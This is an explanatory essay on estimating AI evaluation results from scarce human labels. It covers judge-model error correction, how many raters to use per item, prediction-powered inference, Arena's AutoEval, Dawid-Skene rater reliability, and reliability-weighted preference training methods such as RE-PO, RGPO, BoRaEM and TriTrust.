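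There were too many pairs to label by hand, so Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a judge model and measured its errors on 164 labelled pairs. They took 94 dissimilar pairs from criticisms that expert scientists had marked as unique to one reviewer, and matched 70 similar pairs by hand from the rest. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8% specificity), for an overall accuracy of 92.7%. Two embedding models, which measure how close two texts' vectors are, were 77% and 80% accurate.

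Even a judge this accurate can badly overestimate something rare. GPT-5.4 labelled 6.0% of the pairs from two different human reviewers as similar. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect medical tests, estimates the true share from the observed one:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.060 − 0.032) / 0.840, or about 3.3%. Kim and colleagues report 3.4% from unrounded figures. The drop from 6.0% is large because few pairs are truly similar. If 34 of 1,000 pairs are, the judge finds about 30 of them but also wrongly flags about 31 of the other 966, so half of the matches it reports are false. For pairs from two different AI reviewers, the correction only changes the rate from 20.7% to 20.9%. With the correction, AI reviewers repeat each other about six times as often as humans do, rather than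 about three and a half times. Evaluators can correct a judge model's win rates on the same principle.

The correction depends on the judge's error rates, and the specificity rests on three mistakes in 94 pairs. If the judge had made six, the estimate for human reviewers would have been zero. Kim and colleagues include this uncertainty in their 95% interval for human reviewers, which runs from 0% to 7.7%. The interval for AI reviewers runs from 16.2% to 25.4%, so it is safe to conclude that AI reviewers overlap more, but not that they overlap six times as much. None of the 164 pairs came from two human reviewers, so if the judge makes more or fewer mistakes on human prose, the corrected figure for humans is wrong by an unknown amount.

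### Tversky's objection

The odd-one-out model and SIRL both treat similarity as geometric, with each item in a fixed position. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human similarity judgements don't fit such a model because they are asymmetric and depend on context. People tend to find North Korea more like China than China like North Korea, but distances and inner products are the same in both directions. The odd-one-out model allows for context only in a limited way, since a third object can supply a stronger or weaker rival pair but can't change how similar the first two are.

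A standard reply, which Born and colleagues trace to work by Robert Nosofsky in 1986, keeps the geometry but lets the context change the weight of each dimension. They apply this to vision models with a network that converts an additional context image into a matrix A and calculates the similarity of two images as x_i · A · x_j, instead of the ordinary inner product x_i · x_j. One of their examples uses images of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model without context groups the two vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. When the context is a picture of a deer, people pick the canoe, and so does the context-sensitive model, because it now gives more weight to the presence of animals. Across six models, adding context improved accuracy by between 11% and 17% in relative terms. The best model's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.7%.

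These gains probably overstate how much context affects ordinary similarity judgements. The triplets were derived from a different task, in which people saw a central image and eight others, and picked the two most like the central one. Born and colleagues combined the two picks with an image the person had not chosen, which they treated as the odd one out. This made the correct answer depend on the central image, so a model without access to that image lacked information people had used to choose. The context-sensitive model is also still symmetric, and Born and colleagues accept that it would need to be extended for tasks in which people compare one item with a reference.

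Asking for the odd one out avoids the asymmetry, since none of the three items serves as the reference. The asymmetry can still affect the results when an evaluator asks "how similar is this answer to our model answer?" A short answer may seem very similar to a long one that contains all of it, while the long one seems less similar to the short one.

### Two nearly identical answers

Suppose a user asks how to replace a light switch. Answer A gives detailed, correct instructions that begin with turning the power off at the breaker. Answer B is identical except that it says "on" instead of "off". Answer C is correct but only two sentences long. Which is the odd one out?

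An honest, careful rater will pick C if they compare the text and B if they compare what would happen to the user. Suppose the odd-one-out model gives each answer one number for detail and one for safety, with A at (2, 1), B at (2, 0) and C at (1, 1). The similarities are then 4 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 2 for B and C, so the model predicts that 67% of raters will group A, which is safe, with B, which is dangerous. If the safety numbers double, A and C become the closest pair, with a probability of 87%. The model can represent either view, but the weights it learns depend on what the raters happened to care about.

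Bobu and colleagues start from the principle that two behaviours are different if they differ in even one feature that matters, which would separate A from B. But their method doesn't guarantee this. The simulated people in their experiments chose the two movements closest across all four features combined, so several small differences could outweigh one decisive one. Some human participants also said they had trouble trading off two features.

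A preference label handles this case because any attentive rater prefers A to B. But a developer who uses similarity to save labels might, for instance, inspect one answer in each cluster and give its neighbours the same score, in which case B would get A's high score. The developer can reduce this risk by asking whether a person who followed the two answers would do the same thing, much as Kim and colleagues required two criticisms to make the same complaint and not merely concern the same chart. The developer would also have to select near-duplicates deliberately, since a random triplet from 1,000 answers has about a 1 in 166,500 chance of containing both A and B.

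## Getting reliable estimates from few labels

Labels can be sparse because only a few outputs are labelled or because only a few raters label each one. Labelling few outputs makes an average over all outputs, such as a win rate, less certain. Using few raters per output makes each output's score less certain and hides how much people disagree about it.

### Few answers or few raters

Suppose our developer asks raters whether each answer is acceptable. For half the answers 90% of raters would say yes, and for the other half 30% would, so the average approval rate is 60%. If N answers get K independent labels each, the variance of the estimated average is

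V_between / N + V_within / (N × K)

V_between is the variance of approval rates from one answer to the next, here 0.09. V_within is the average variance of the labels on a single answer, here 0.15. The developer can pay for 3,000 labels, which fixes N × K and therefore the second term. The first term shrinks as N grows, so the best plan is one label on each of 3,000 answers, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Three labels on each of 1,000 answers give 1.2 points, and thirty labels on each of 100 give 3.1. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern in real ratings, where rankings of systems were consistently more stable when raters scored n documents once than when they scored half as many documents twice.

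But with one label per answer, the developer can't tell the good answers from the bad ones. The labels would average 60% whether raters split 60–40 on every answer or all approved of the same 60% of answers.

To score individual items, an evaluator needs several raters on each. The Spearman-Brown formula, an old result from psychological testing, gives the number. If ρ is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same items, the average scores of two separate panels of k raters should correlate at

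kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, bases its planning on an earlier collection of 11,075 rated drawings, where ρ was 0.39 for creativity. At that ρ, the average ratings from two panels of eight would correlate at 0.84, and panels of five would be enough to reach 0.75. *PainterBench* uses 12 raters because its pilot covered only 30 drawings, too few to rule out a much lower ρ.

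### Dividing a fixed budget

Sometimes the evaluator wants to compare two models by how well they reproduce the whole range of human opinion. Researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a budget for this. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, built a simulator that works as follows:

1. For each item, it draws a set of probabilities for the possible labels, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". The researchers fitted the distribution of these probabilities to real datasets.
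2. It draws K human labels from those probabilities, and K labels from model A, which is a perfect imitation of the raters. Model B's labels come from the same probabilities mixed with random noise.
3. It measures how much closer A is to the human labels than B is. It then repeats the exercise with A and B randomly swapped, to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

The experiments covered budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and from 1 to 500 raters per item. The table shows the smallest budget at which A's advantage was statistically significant when noise made up 30% of B's mixture, and the K that gave the clearest result at that budget. "Accuracy" compares only the most common label on each item. "Total variation" compares the share of every label, so it distinguishes a 55–45 split from a 95–5 split.

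| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 social media comments, 17,280 raters | 2,500 labels, K = 1 | 1,000 labels, K = 120 |
| DICES | 350 chatbot conversations, 123 raters | 1,000 labels, K = 1 | 500 labels, K = 80 |
| D3code | 4,554 possibly offensive items, 4,309 raters from 21 countries | 2,500 labels, K = 2 | 1,000 labels, K = 140 |
| JobsQ1 | 2,000 tweets about work, 5 raters each | 250 labels, K = 1 | 250 labels, K = 40 |
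| JobsQ3 | The same tweets with another question | 500 labels, K = 100 | 250 labels, K = 240 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five datasets. For total variation, the best number was always far above ten. With a single rater, every item looks unanimous, so if opinion is evenly split, a perfect imitation of the raters appears completely wrong half the time. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in their summary for Google, *Building better AI benchmarks*, that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often needed, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough if they are divided well.

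The 1,000-label figure may not hold for real models. At 120 raters per item, 1,000 labels cover about eight comments. That is enough in the simulator because model B is noisy on every item. A real model might fail on only one question in fifty, and an eight-question test would miss that failure 85% of the time. The best number of raters per item, K, also depends on the statistic. In these datasets, the confidence interval for total variation was narrowest with one to eight raters. Pandita and colleagues did not check their recommendations against newly collected labels, which they say their lab couldn't afford, and they extrapolated the tweet figures from five raters to as many as 240.

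The simulator also treats each label as coming from a new person. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounts for raters who label many items and may be strict on all of them. This raised the budgets needed, and for one measure on DICES it moved the best K from 40 to 100. I would therefore treat "more than ten" as a reasonable minimum rather than an exact target when the spread of opinion matters, provided that the evaluator also covers enough items to represent the inputs the model will receive.

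### Adding a judge model's labels

A judge model can label every output cheaply, but its labels may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and four co-authors published in 2023, uses a small number of human labels to remove the bias. It starts from an identity:

average human label = average judge label + average of (human label − judge label)

The evaluator can calculate the first term on the right over all the outputs. The second term needs human labels, but a random sample is enough to estimate it.

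Suppose a judge model approves 62% of our developer's 10,000 answers, and raters then label a random 200 of them. On those 200, the judge approves 61% and the raters approve 55%, so the raters are 6 points stricter. The estimate for all 10,000 is 62 + (55 − 61) = 56%. This is one point higher than the estimate from the human labels alone because the judge approved a smaller share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample's answers are slightly worse than average.

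The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample. If the developer had labelled only answers that users complained about, the 6-point gap might not apply to the other answers.

### How good the judge has to be

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With yes-or-no labels, the gap between human and judge is 0 when they agree and either 1 or −1 when they disagree. Its square is therefore 1 exactly when they disagree, and its variance is

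disagreement rate − (average gap)²

The average gap here is −0.06, and its square is only 0.0036, so the variance of the gap is almost the same as the disagreement rate. The human labels have a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25, so the judge helps only if it disagrees with the raters on less than about a quarter of the answers. With human labels alone, the 95% margin of error is 6.9 points. Adding the judge lowers it to 6.2 if the judge and raters agree 80% of the time, but raises it to 7.9 if they agree 68% of the time.

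A later version, called PPI++ or power tuning, adds a weight, λ, for the judge:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge average on all outputs − judge average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method, and 0 uses the human labels alone. The best value is roughly the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels, reduced slightly if the unlabelled set isn't much larger than the sample. A judge whose labels are uncorrelated with the raters' gets a weight of 0. The next table applies these formulas to the developer's 200 labels and shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge. It stops at 94% agreement because the 6-point gap rules out anything higher.

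| Agreement with raters | Plain method | Power-tuned method | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 154 | 227 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 197 | 262 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 246 | 307 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 490 | 540 | 0.80 |
| 94% | 810 | 855 | 0.88 |

With the best λ, using the judge never makes the estimate less precise. But the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few human labels, which can erase a small theoretical gain.

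Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, gives a real example from product search, where the aim was to estimate what share of the top four results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels on 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give on their own. Claude's labels cost $946, but 3,000 queries gave almost the same precision as 60,000. Beyond about 100 LLM-labelled items per human label, nearly all the remaining error comes from the human sample, which more LLM labels can't reduce.

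Evaluators face a similar limit when they want to certify that a model's failure rate is below some threshold. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show that a test using a judge outperforms one using human labels alone only if the judge catches enough of the failures and raises few enough false alarms. The evaluator must estimate both rates from human labels. In their comparison, with 100 human labels and 10,000 outputs scored by the judge, every practical method did worse than an ideal test that used the judge's true rates.

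### GPT-5.2 on Arena's votes

Judges often fall short of the agreement these methods need. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, asked GPT-5.2 to pick the better answer in comparisons from a public release of about 55,000 Arena votes. Its choice matched the voter's 68.34% of the time.

Xu and Sun calculated that figure from the 39,716 comparisons left after they removed ties, and GPT-5.2 had to answer A or B. Had they kept the ties and counted each as a disagreement, agreement would have been about 50%. Ties also lower measured agreement between people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), human agreement on MT-bench was 63% with ties and 81% without. An evaluator should therefore check how a study handled ties before using its agreement rate in the formulas above.

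Xu and Sun then tried to estimate the win rate of one model, a preview version of GPT-4 that won 76.0% of its 5,360 comparisons. GPT-5.2 agreed with voters on 72.05% of these, more than the earlier 68.34% but less than the 76% that always guessing a GPT-4 win would have achieved. The correlation between the judge's choices and the voters' was only 0.18. According to the formulas, the plain method would make 100 human labels worth only about 66, while power tuning could make them worth at most about 103. This fits the experiment, in which power tuning helped only marginally.

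Their own method did better by using GPT-5.2's labels only where the model seemed likely to agree with the voter. They trained a classifier to predict this agreement from the text. They applied the same filter to the human-labelled sample, so the correction remained unbiased. However, training the classifier also takes human labels, and an evaluator who has none yet would have to count those in the budget.

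A stronger judge could only partly solve the problem, because each Arena comparison has a single vote. If 75% of visitors would prefer answer A, even a judge that always identifies the majority's choice will match only 75% of individual votes. Judges also have the most trouble comparing models of similar quality, which is where evaluators need the most labels. On MT-bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two models widened.

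### Choosing the next comparison

Another way to save labels is to choose comparisons based on the results so far, as Arena does by concentrating votes on closely matched models.

Using early results to decide whether to collect more comparisons can bias a simple average. Suppose a new model would win exactly half its comparisons in the long run. The platform shows it twice, drops it if it loses both times, and otherwise shows it twice more. Its measured win rate will average 43.75%, because a model that loses twice gets no further comparisons to raise its score, while one that wins twice gets two more that tend to lower it.

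Choosing which pairs to compare adaptively also changes Bradley-Terry scores when the model fits imperfectly. In an earlier example, A beat B in 8 of 10 comparisons, B beat C in 6 of 10, and A and C split 5–5. In the best fit, C scores slightly above B. If the platform had collected 100 comparisons of B and C, with B still winning 60%, B would score above C. The order would change even though raters' preferences stayed the same, and collecting more votes in the same proportions would not correct it.

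The standard correction is Arena's reweighting, which divides each vote's weight by the pair's selection probability at that moment. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a judge model. Its method, PP-Rank, starts with the judge's predictions for every pair of models on a large set of prompts that no human has rated. It then corrects them using the weighted differences between human votes and judge predictions. Each pair gets its own λ, so the method can rely on the judge for some pairs and largely ignore it for others. The confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even though earlier votes influenced which comparisons came later.

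The correction makes the ranking independent of the platform's choice of pairs, but it can't make the Bradley-Terry model fit. In the example, it would give all three pairs equal weight and keep C above B. It also requires the platform to keep showing every pair with some minimum probability. A platform that drops a model entirely, as in the first example, has no later votes to reweight. If some probabilities are very small, a few votes with huge weights can dominate the result. Sargent and colleagues prove that when human votes are noisy and a pair's probability of being shown shrinks towards zero, the error in that pair's estimated win rate falls more slowly than usual, even with a good judge.

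In synthetic experiments, PP-Rank cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision, because it needed fewer of the expensive comparisons. In tests with real prompts and answers, it also gave narrower intervals than human votes alone. Neither set of tests was run on a live platform, where prompts and preferences change over time. But extra precision is clearly needed. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard on which the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29.

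### Arena's AutoEval

On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which scores a new model before people have voted on it. Arena describes four steps:

1. It samples real prompts and answers from its live comparisons.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. A reward model, trained on millions of Arena votes, scores the new answer and the existing one. The difference becomes a fractional vote, such as 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other.
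4. Arena adds these votes to the human votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual.

The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted. Arena reports that its reward model for text predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5, which is plausible given how many votes the model was trained on.

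To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored the models released after that date. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and most scores fell well within the live scores' confidence intervals. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval identified the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. On Arena's scale, a 10-point gap means a win rate of about 51.4%, which would take some 4,600 direct comparisons to distinguish from a tie. These are Arena's own results, but testing on later models is a fair design, and the results support using AutoEval to shortlist models like those it was tested on.

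The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose AutoEval puts 39 of 40 models in the right relative order but places the other 14 positions too high. Spearman's correlation, a common measure of agreement between rankings, would still be 0.98. LMSYS (2024), the group then behind Chatbot Arena, warned that this measure can mislead because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the rankings. Arena's head-to-head results make a large error unlikely among the models tested, since AutoEval never reversed the order of two models more than 15 points apart. But even if AutoEval had scored 40 models without a serious error, the true failure rate for similar models could still be as high as 7%.

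The results are much less informative about a new kind of model. The reward model learned from votes on earlier models' answers, and most models released within a few months of each other probably have similar styles and weaknesses. A model that writes very differently, or whose developer trained it to score well with a similar reward model, could get a score that visitors' votes wouldn't support.

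*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's errors can depend heavily on the model it is judging. Fiedler measured each judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When he used one set of error rates to correct the results for both models, in one comparison he got a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Those judges marked answers right or wrong, and Arena's reward model may be steadier, but a correlation across past models can't show that it will be steady for the next one.

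On the day a new model is released, AutoEval has the judge's average for it but no human votes to show how far that average is from people's. Prediction-powered inference could estimate this gap directly from a few hundred votes on the model's own answers. This first estimate would be precise enough to reveal a large error, but not to separate close rivals. Until those votes arrive, an AutoEval score for an unusual model depends on the assumption that people will like its answers for the same reasons they liked earlier models' answers.

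## Estimating how reliable each rater is

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge model's labels but treats the human labels as correct. But some raters are more careful or better informed than others, and a developer who knew which ones could give their labels more weight. A rater's reliability is the probability that their label matches the one the evaluator would give. Most outputs have no label from the evaluator, so the developer usually has to estimate reliability from how raters agree and disagree with each other.

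### Agreement with the majority

Scoring raters by how often they agree with the majority, the obvious estimate of reliability, can hide large differences between them. Suppose three raters judge the same pairs of answers. One is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, with independent mistakes. The majority is then right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the good rater's judgments alone. Yet the good rater agrees with the majority 82% of the time and each weak rater 76%. The 30-point difference in reliability becomes a six-point difference in agreement, partly because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority.

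If the developer knew the reliabilities, they could weight the votes properly. When both answers are equally likely to be better beforehand, a vote from a rater with reliability p multiplies the odds of that rater's choice by p / (1 − p). This is 9 for the good rater and 1.5 for each weak one. Suppose the good rater prefers A and both weak raters prefer B. The odds for A are

9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4

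so A is better with a probability of 80%, even though it lost the vote. It would take six weak raters to outweigh the good one. A rater who is right half the time adds nothing. A rater who is right only 10% of the time is as useful as the good rater, once the developer knows to reverse the labels.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The developer needs the right answers to estimate each rater's reliability, but also needs the reliabilities to estimate the right answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published what became the standard solution, which uses expectation-maximisation (EM) to alternate between the two estimates until they stop changing.

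Dawid and Skene describe each rater by a confusion matrix instead of a single number. The entry C_tk is the probability that the rater gives label k when the true label is t. This can represent a rater who recognises the better answer but often calls the pair a tie. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the algorithm to preference data with three possible labels, which are A, B and tie. It works as follows:

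1. Guess the probability of each true label for each comparison. A common first guess is the share of votes that each label received.
2. Estimate each rater's matrix from these probabilities. To get C_tk, add up the probability of t over the comparisons to which the rater gave label k, and divide by its sum over all the comparisons they labelled.
3. Estimate how common each true label is, π_t, by averaging its probability over all comparisons.
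4. Recalculate the probabilities for each comparison. The probability of t is proportional to π_t multiplied by the C_tk of every label the comparison received.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round leaves the collected labels at least as probable under the model as before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. It can also be slow. With unlimited labels from the three raters above and the majority vote as the first guess, the first estimates of reliability are the misleading 82% and 76%. When only the good rater prefers A, these estimates give A a probability of just 31%. That figure passes 50% in the sixth round and takes many more rounds to approach 80%, so a developer who stops early gets results close to a majority vote.

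### Recovering reliability from correlations

A short calculation shows how agreement can reveal reliability when nobody knows any right answers. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. If A and B are each better half the time and the raters' errors are independent, the correlation between two raters' votes is

(2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are their reliabilities. The factor 2p − 1 is 0.8 for the good rater and 0.2 for each weak one. The good rater's votes therefore correlate at 0.16 with each weak rater's, and the weak raters' votes correlate at 0.04 with each other's. In plainer terms, the good rater agrees with each weak one 58% of the time, and the weak raters agree with each other 52% of the time.

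A developer who sees only the three correlations can work backwards. Multiplying the good rater's two correlations and dividing by the third cancels both weak raters' factors:

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

The good rater's factor is therefore 0.8, which means a reliability of 90%. Dividing 0.16 by 0.8 gives each weak rater a factor of 0.2, which means a reliability of 60%.

In practice the developer has to estimate the correlations, and small ones are hard to measure. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.04 runs from just below zero to about 0.10. An estimate of 0.10 would put the good rater's reliability at 75%, while with 0.02 the formula would give an impossible figure above 100%. EM keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%, but it can't make up for the lack of data.

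The developer can balance the labels by deciding at random which answer to call A. Randomising the order separately for each rater also helps, because two people who always click the answer on the left would agree every time if they saw the same order, but only half the time if their orders were independent.

### When two raters copy each other

Now suppose the weak raters copy each other, so that they always give the same label and are still right 60% of the time. Their correlation rises from 0.04 to 1, while each still correlates at 0.16 with the good rater. The same calculation gives

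(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 1 = 0.0256

The good rater's factor is now 0.16, which gives an estimated reliability of 58%. Each copier's factor is 0.16 / 0.16 = 1, which gives an estimated reliability of 100%. The developer would follow the copiers on every comparison, treating their answers as certain, and be wrong 40% of the time.

Even occasional copying can distort the results. If the weak raters copy each other on one comparison in eight and otherwise judge independently, the formula gives all three raters a reliability of 70%. If they copy on only about one in twenty, the two weak raters still win the weighted vote whenever they both disagree with the good one.

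Copying violates the premise that raters make their errors independently. Two honest raters who never confer can also make correlated errors if both like long answers or paste the question into the same chatbot. Errors are also correlated when some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose half the comparisons are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half so hard that everyone guesses. Each rater is right 75% of the time, but the formula gives 85%, because it counts their agreement on the easy comparisons as evidence of skill on all of them. The method also assumes that reliability stays constant and that each comparison has one right answer, so a rater with different values looks like one who makes mistakes.

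With a fourth rater, the developer can partly check whether the raters' errors are independent. Four raters can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split the developer multiplies the two pairs' correlations. If the errors are independent, the three products should be equal. If one rater copies another, the product that includes their correlation will be too large. Three raters are too few for this check, because three reliabilities can usually fit three correlations exactly. Even with four, if all the raters share a taste for long answers to a similar degree, the products still match and the algorithm treats that taste as the truth.

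Even if raters' errors are perfectly independent, the correlations between their ratings can't show whether most raters are better or worse than chance. Raters who are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time have factors of −0.8, −0.2 and −0.2, which produce exactly the same correlations as raters who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The developer has to either assume that most raters are better than chance, as EM effectively does when it starts from the majority vote, or test some of them on anchor items, whose fixed labels the evaluator trusts.

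### Reliability in preference training

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to training language models. Several start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO gives every label equal weight.

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), a method from Huang and colleagues, requires several labels on each comparison. They run the Dawid-Skene algorithm, discard every comparison whose most probable label is a tie, and give the rest more weight when the reliable raters agree more strongly. The weighting is mild, since an evenly split comparison still gets a weight of 0.5 and none gets more than 1.

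Most preference data has only one label per comparison, so a rater may share no comparisons with anyone else. RE-PO, which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *RE-PO*, gets around this by using the model in training as the second opinion. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability p of really being better, and the rater's reliability is η, the label is correct with a probability of

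w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

Suppose a rater prefers an answer that the model gives only a 20% chance of being better. The probability w that this label is correct is 69% if the rater's reliability is 0.9, and 27% if it is 0.6. Training then weights the recorded preference by w and its reverse by 1 − w, and the rater's new reliability is the average w across their labels.

This method uses the model being trained to assess the raters whose labels train it. Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers each rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They accept that a badly misaligned starting model could make wrong labels look right. A milder version of this problem seems likely in practice, because a model that already favours long answers will assign high reliability to raters who also favour them.

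RE-PO assumes that a rater reverses the right label equally often on easy and hard comparisons, as someone might by misclicking. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, instead assume that raters make more mistakes on close calls. They multiply the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a rater's competence, β, which runs from −1 to 1:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (s_A − s_B))

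When two items' scores differ by 2, a rater with a competence of 1 picks the better item 88% of the time. This falls to 73% at a competence of 0.5, 50% at 0 and 12% at −1. The BoRaEM algorithm learns the scores and competences together. It gives each item its own score and does not train a language model.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula, but its method, TriTrust, learns a reward model for robot behaviour. A rater whose labels consistently contradict the reward model gets a negative value, which reverses those labels. Like RE-PO, TriTrust doesn't need two raters to label the same comparison.

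The next table compares each method with a version that weights all raters equally. For RE-PO and RGPO, that version is ordinary DPO. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, and are corrected for answer length.

| Method | Raters | Measure | Equal weights | With reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | 227 people (MultiPref) | Win rate of Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
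| RE-PO | The same 227 | Win rate of Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RGPO | The same 227 | Win rate of Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | The same 227 | Win rate of Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| RGPO | People without known identities (HelpSteer2) | Win rate of Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| BoRaEM | 4,091 people | Accuracy on which of two faces is older | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| BoRaEM | 624 people | Accuracy on which of two passages is harder | 68.0% | 69.6% |
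| TriTrust | 3 reliable simulated raters and 1 contrary one | Success rate on a robot-arm task | Near 0% | About 85% |

### How much the gains depend on knowing the raters

The language-model results with real raters are encouraging but modest. A judge model did the scoring, so the results don't show that people prefer the resulting models. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref test with a different judge and found similar gains. Their largest improvement for DPO, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral, came from other data that did not identify the raters. They treated all those labels as the work of one person, so the result can't show that RE-PO distinguishes good raters from bad ones. The improvement also depended on the settings. Across seven other combinations of starting reliability and update speed, the gain over ordinary DPO was between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

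The source of RGPO's gains is similarly unclear. HelpSteer2, a public set of human ratings, doesn't identify who gave each rating, so Huang and colleagues treated all the ratings listed first as one rater's, all those listed second as another's, and so on up to six. They found systematic differences between these positions, though a position doesn't necessarily correspond to one person. The method still improved the results, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from discarding unclear comparisons, whoever labelled them. RGPO treated 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting. But discarding the comparisons raters felt least confident about raised Llama's win rate only from 35.6% to 36.1%, so simple filtering doesn't explain the whole gain. Across all the training methods, models and tests Huang and colleagues tried, 32 of 36 results improved and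 four got slightly worse.

The two methods also give the same raters different reliability scores. In RGPO, the 227 MultiPref raters average 0.65, and most fall between 0.5 and 0.8. In RE-PO, most are close to 1. The scales differ because RGPO counts ties as a third label, so random guessing scores about 0.33 rather than the 0.5 it would score in RE-PO. RE-PO also starts every rater at a high value. Developers therefore shouldn't apply a cutoff chosen for one method to another. They should also check how many comparisons the lowest scorers labelled before dismissing them, because Huang and colleagues found that most raters with very low scores had labelled too few for a stable estimate.

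BoRaEM may have gained so little on faces because the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed test questions about pairs with a large age difference, and because each face appeared in about 55 comparisons, so most of the remaining errors could cancel out. Each passage had fewer comparisons and the gain was larger, although Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, did slightly better still, at 70.0%. Shejole and colleagues also added simulated spammers to the face data. These clicked at random, always chose the same side or reversed the right answer. As the spammers' share rose to 44%, plain Bradley-Terry scores became much less accurate, while BoRaEM's lost little accuracy. In synthetic data without contrary raters, though, modelling raters' competence made the results slightly worse when labels were sparse, because the algorithm had to estimate more numbers from the same data.

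Simulations favour these methods because the simulated raters follow the rules that the methods assume. Hosseini and colleagues had each contrary rater prefer the worse behaviour as consistently as reliable raters preferred the better one, which made the contrary raters informative. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, the robot scored 263 with two reliable raters and three random ones, and 533 when a contrary rater replaced one of the random ones. TriTrust mostly learned to ignore raters who were contrary only some of the time.

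Reversing labels also requires a way to tell which side is right. TriTrust starts with a reward model that scores everything equally, so its first step follows whichever side has more raters. It learned the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one contrary one, but learned the reverse every time with one reliable rater and three contrary ones. In a wider test with ten raters, it succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered contrary ones. Ratings alone can't show which side is right, and the correlations have the same ambiguity.

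### When most raters are adversarial

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that an evaluator who provides a few labels can find nearly the best items even if most raters are dishonest, work together and know how the honest raters behave.

In the basic version of their theorem there are as many raters as items, and each rater scores a random selection of items from 0 to 1. At least a share α of the raters are reliable, but the evaluator doesn't know which. The evaluator wants to select the best share β of the items. With a probability of at least 99%, the average quality of the selected items is within ε of the best possible if

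ratings per rater ≥ C₁ / (β α³ ε⁴)

ratings by the evaluator ≥ C₂ × log(1 / (αβε)) / (β ε²)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. Neither requirement grows with the number of items, so the evaluator's work stays the same whether there are ten thousand items or ten million.

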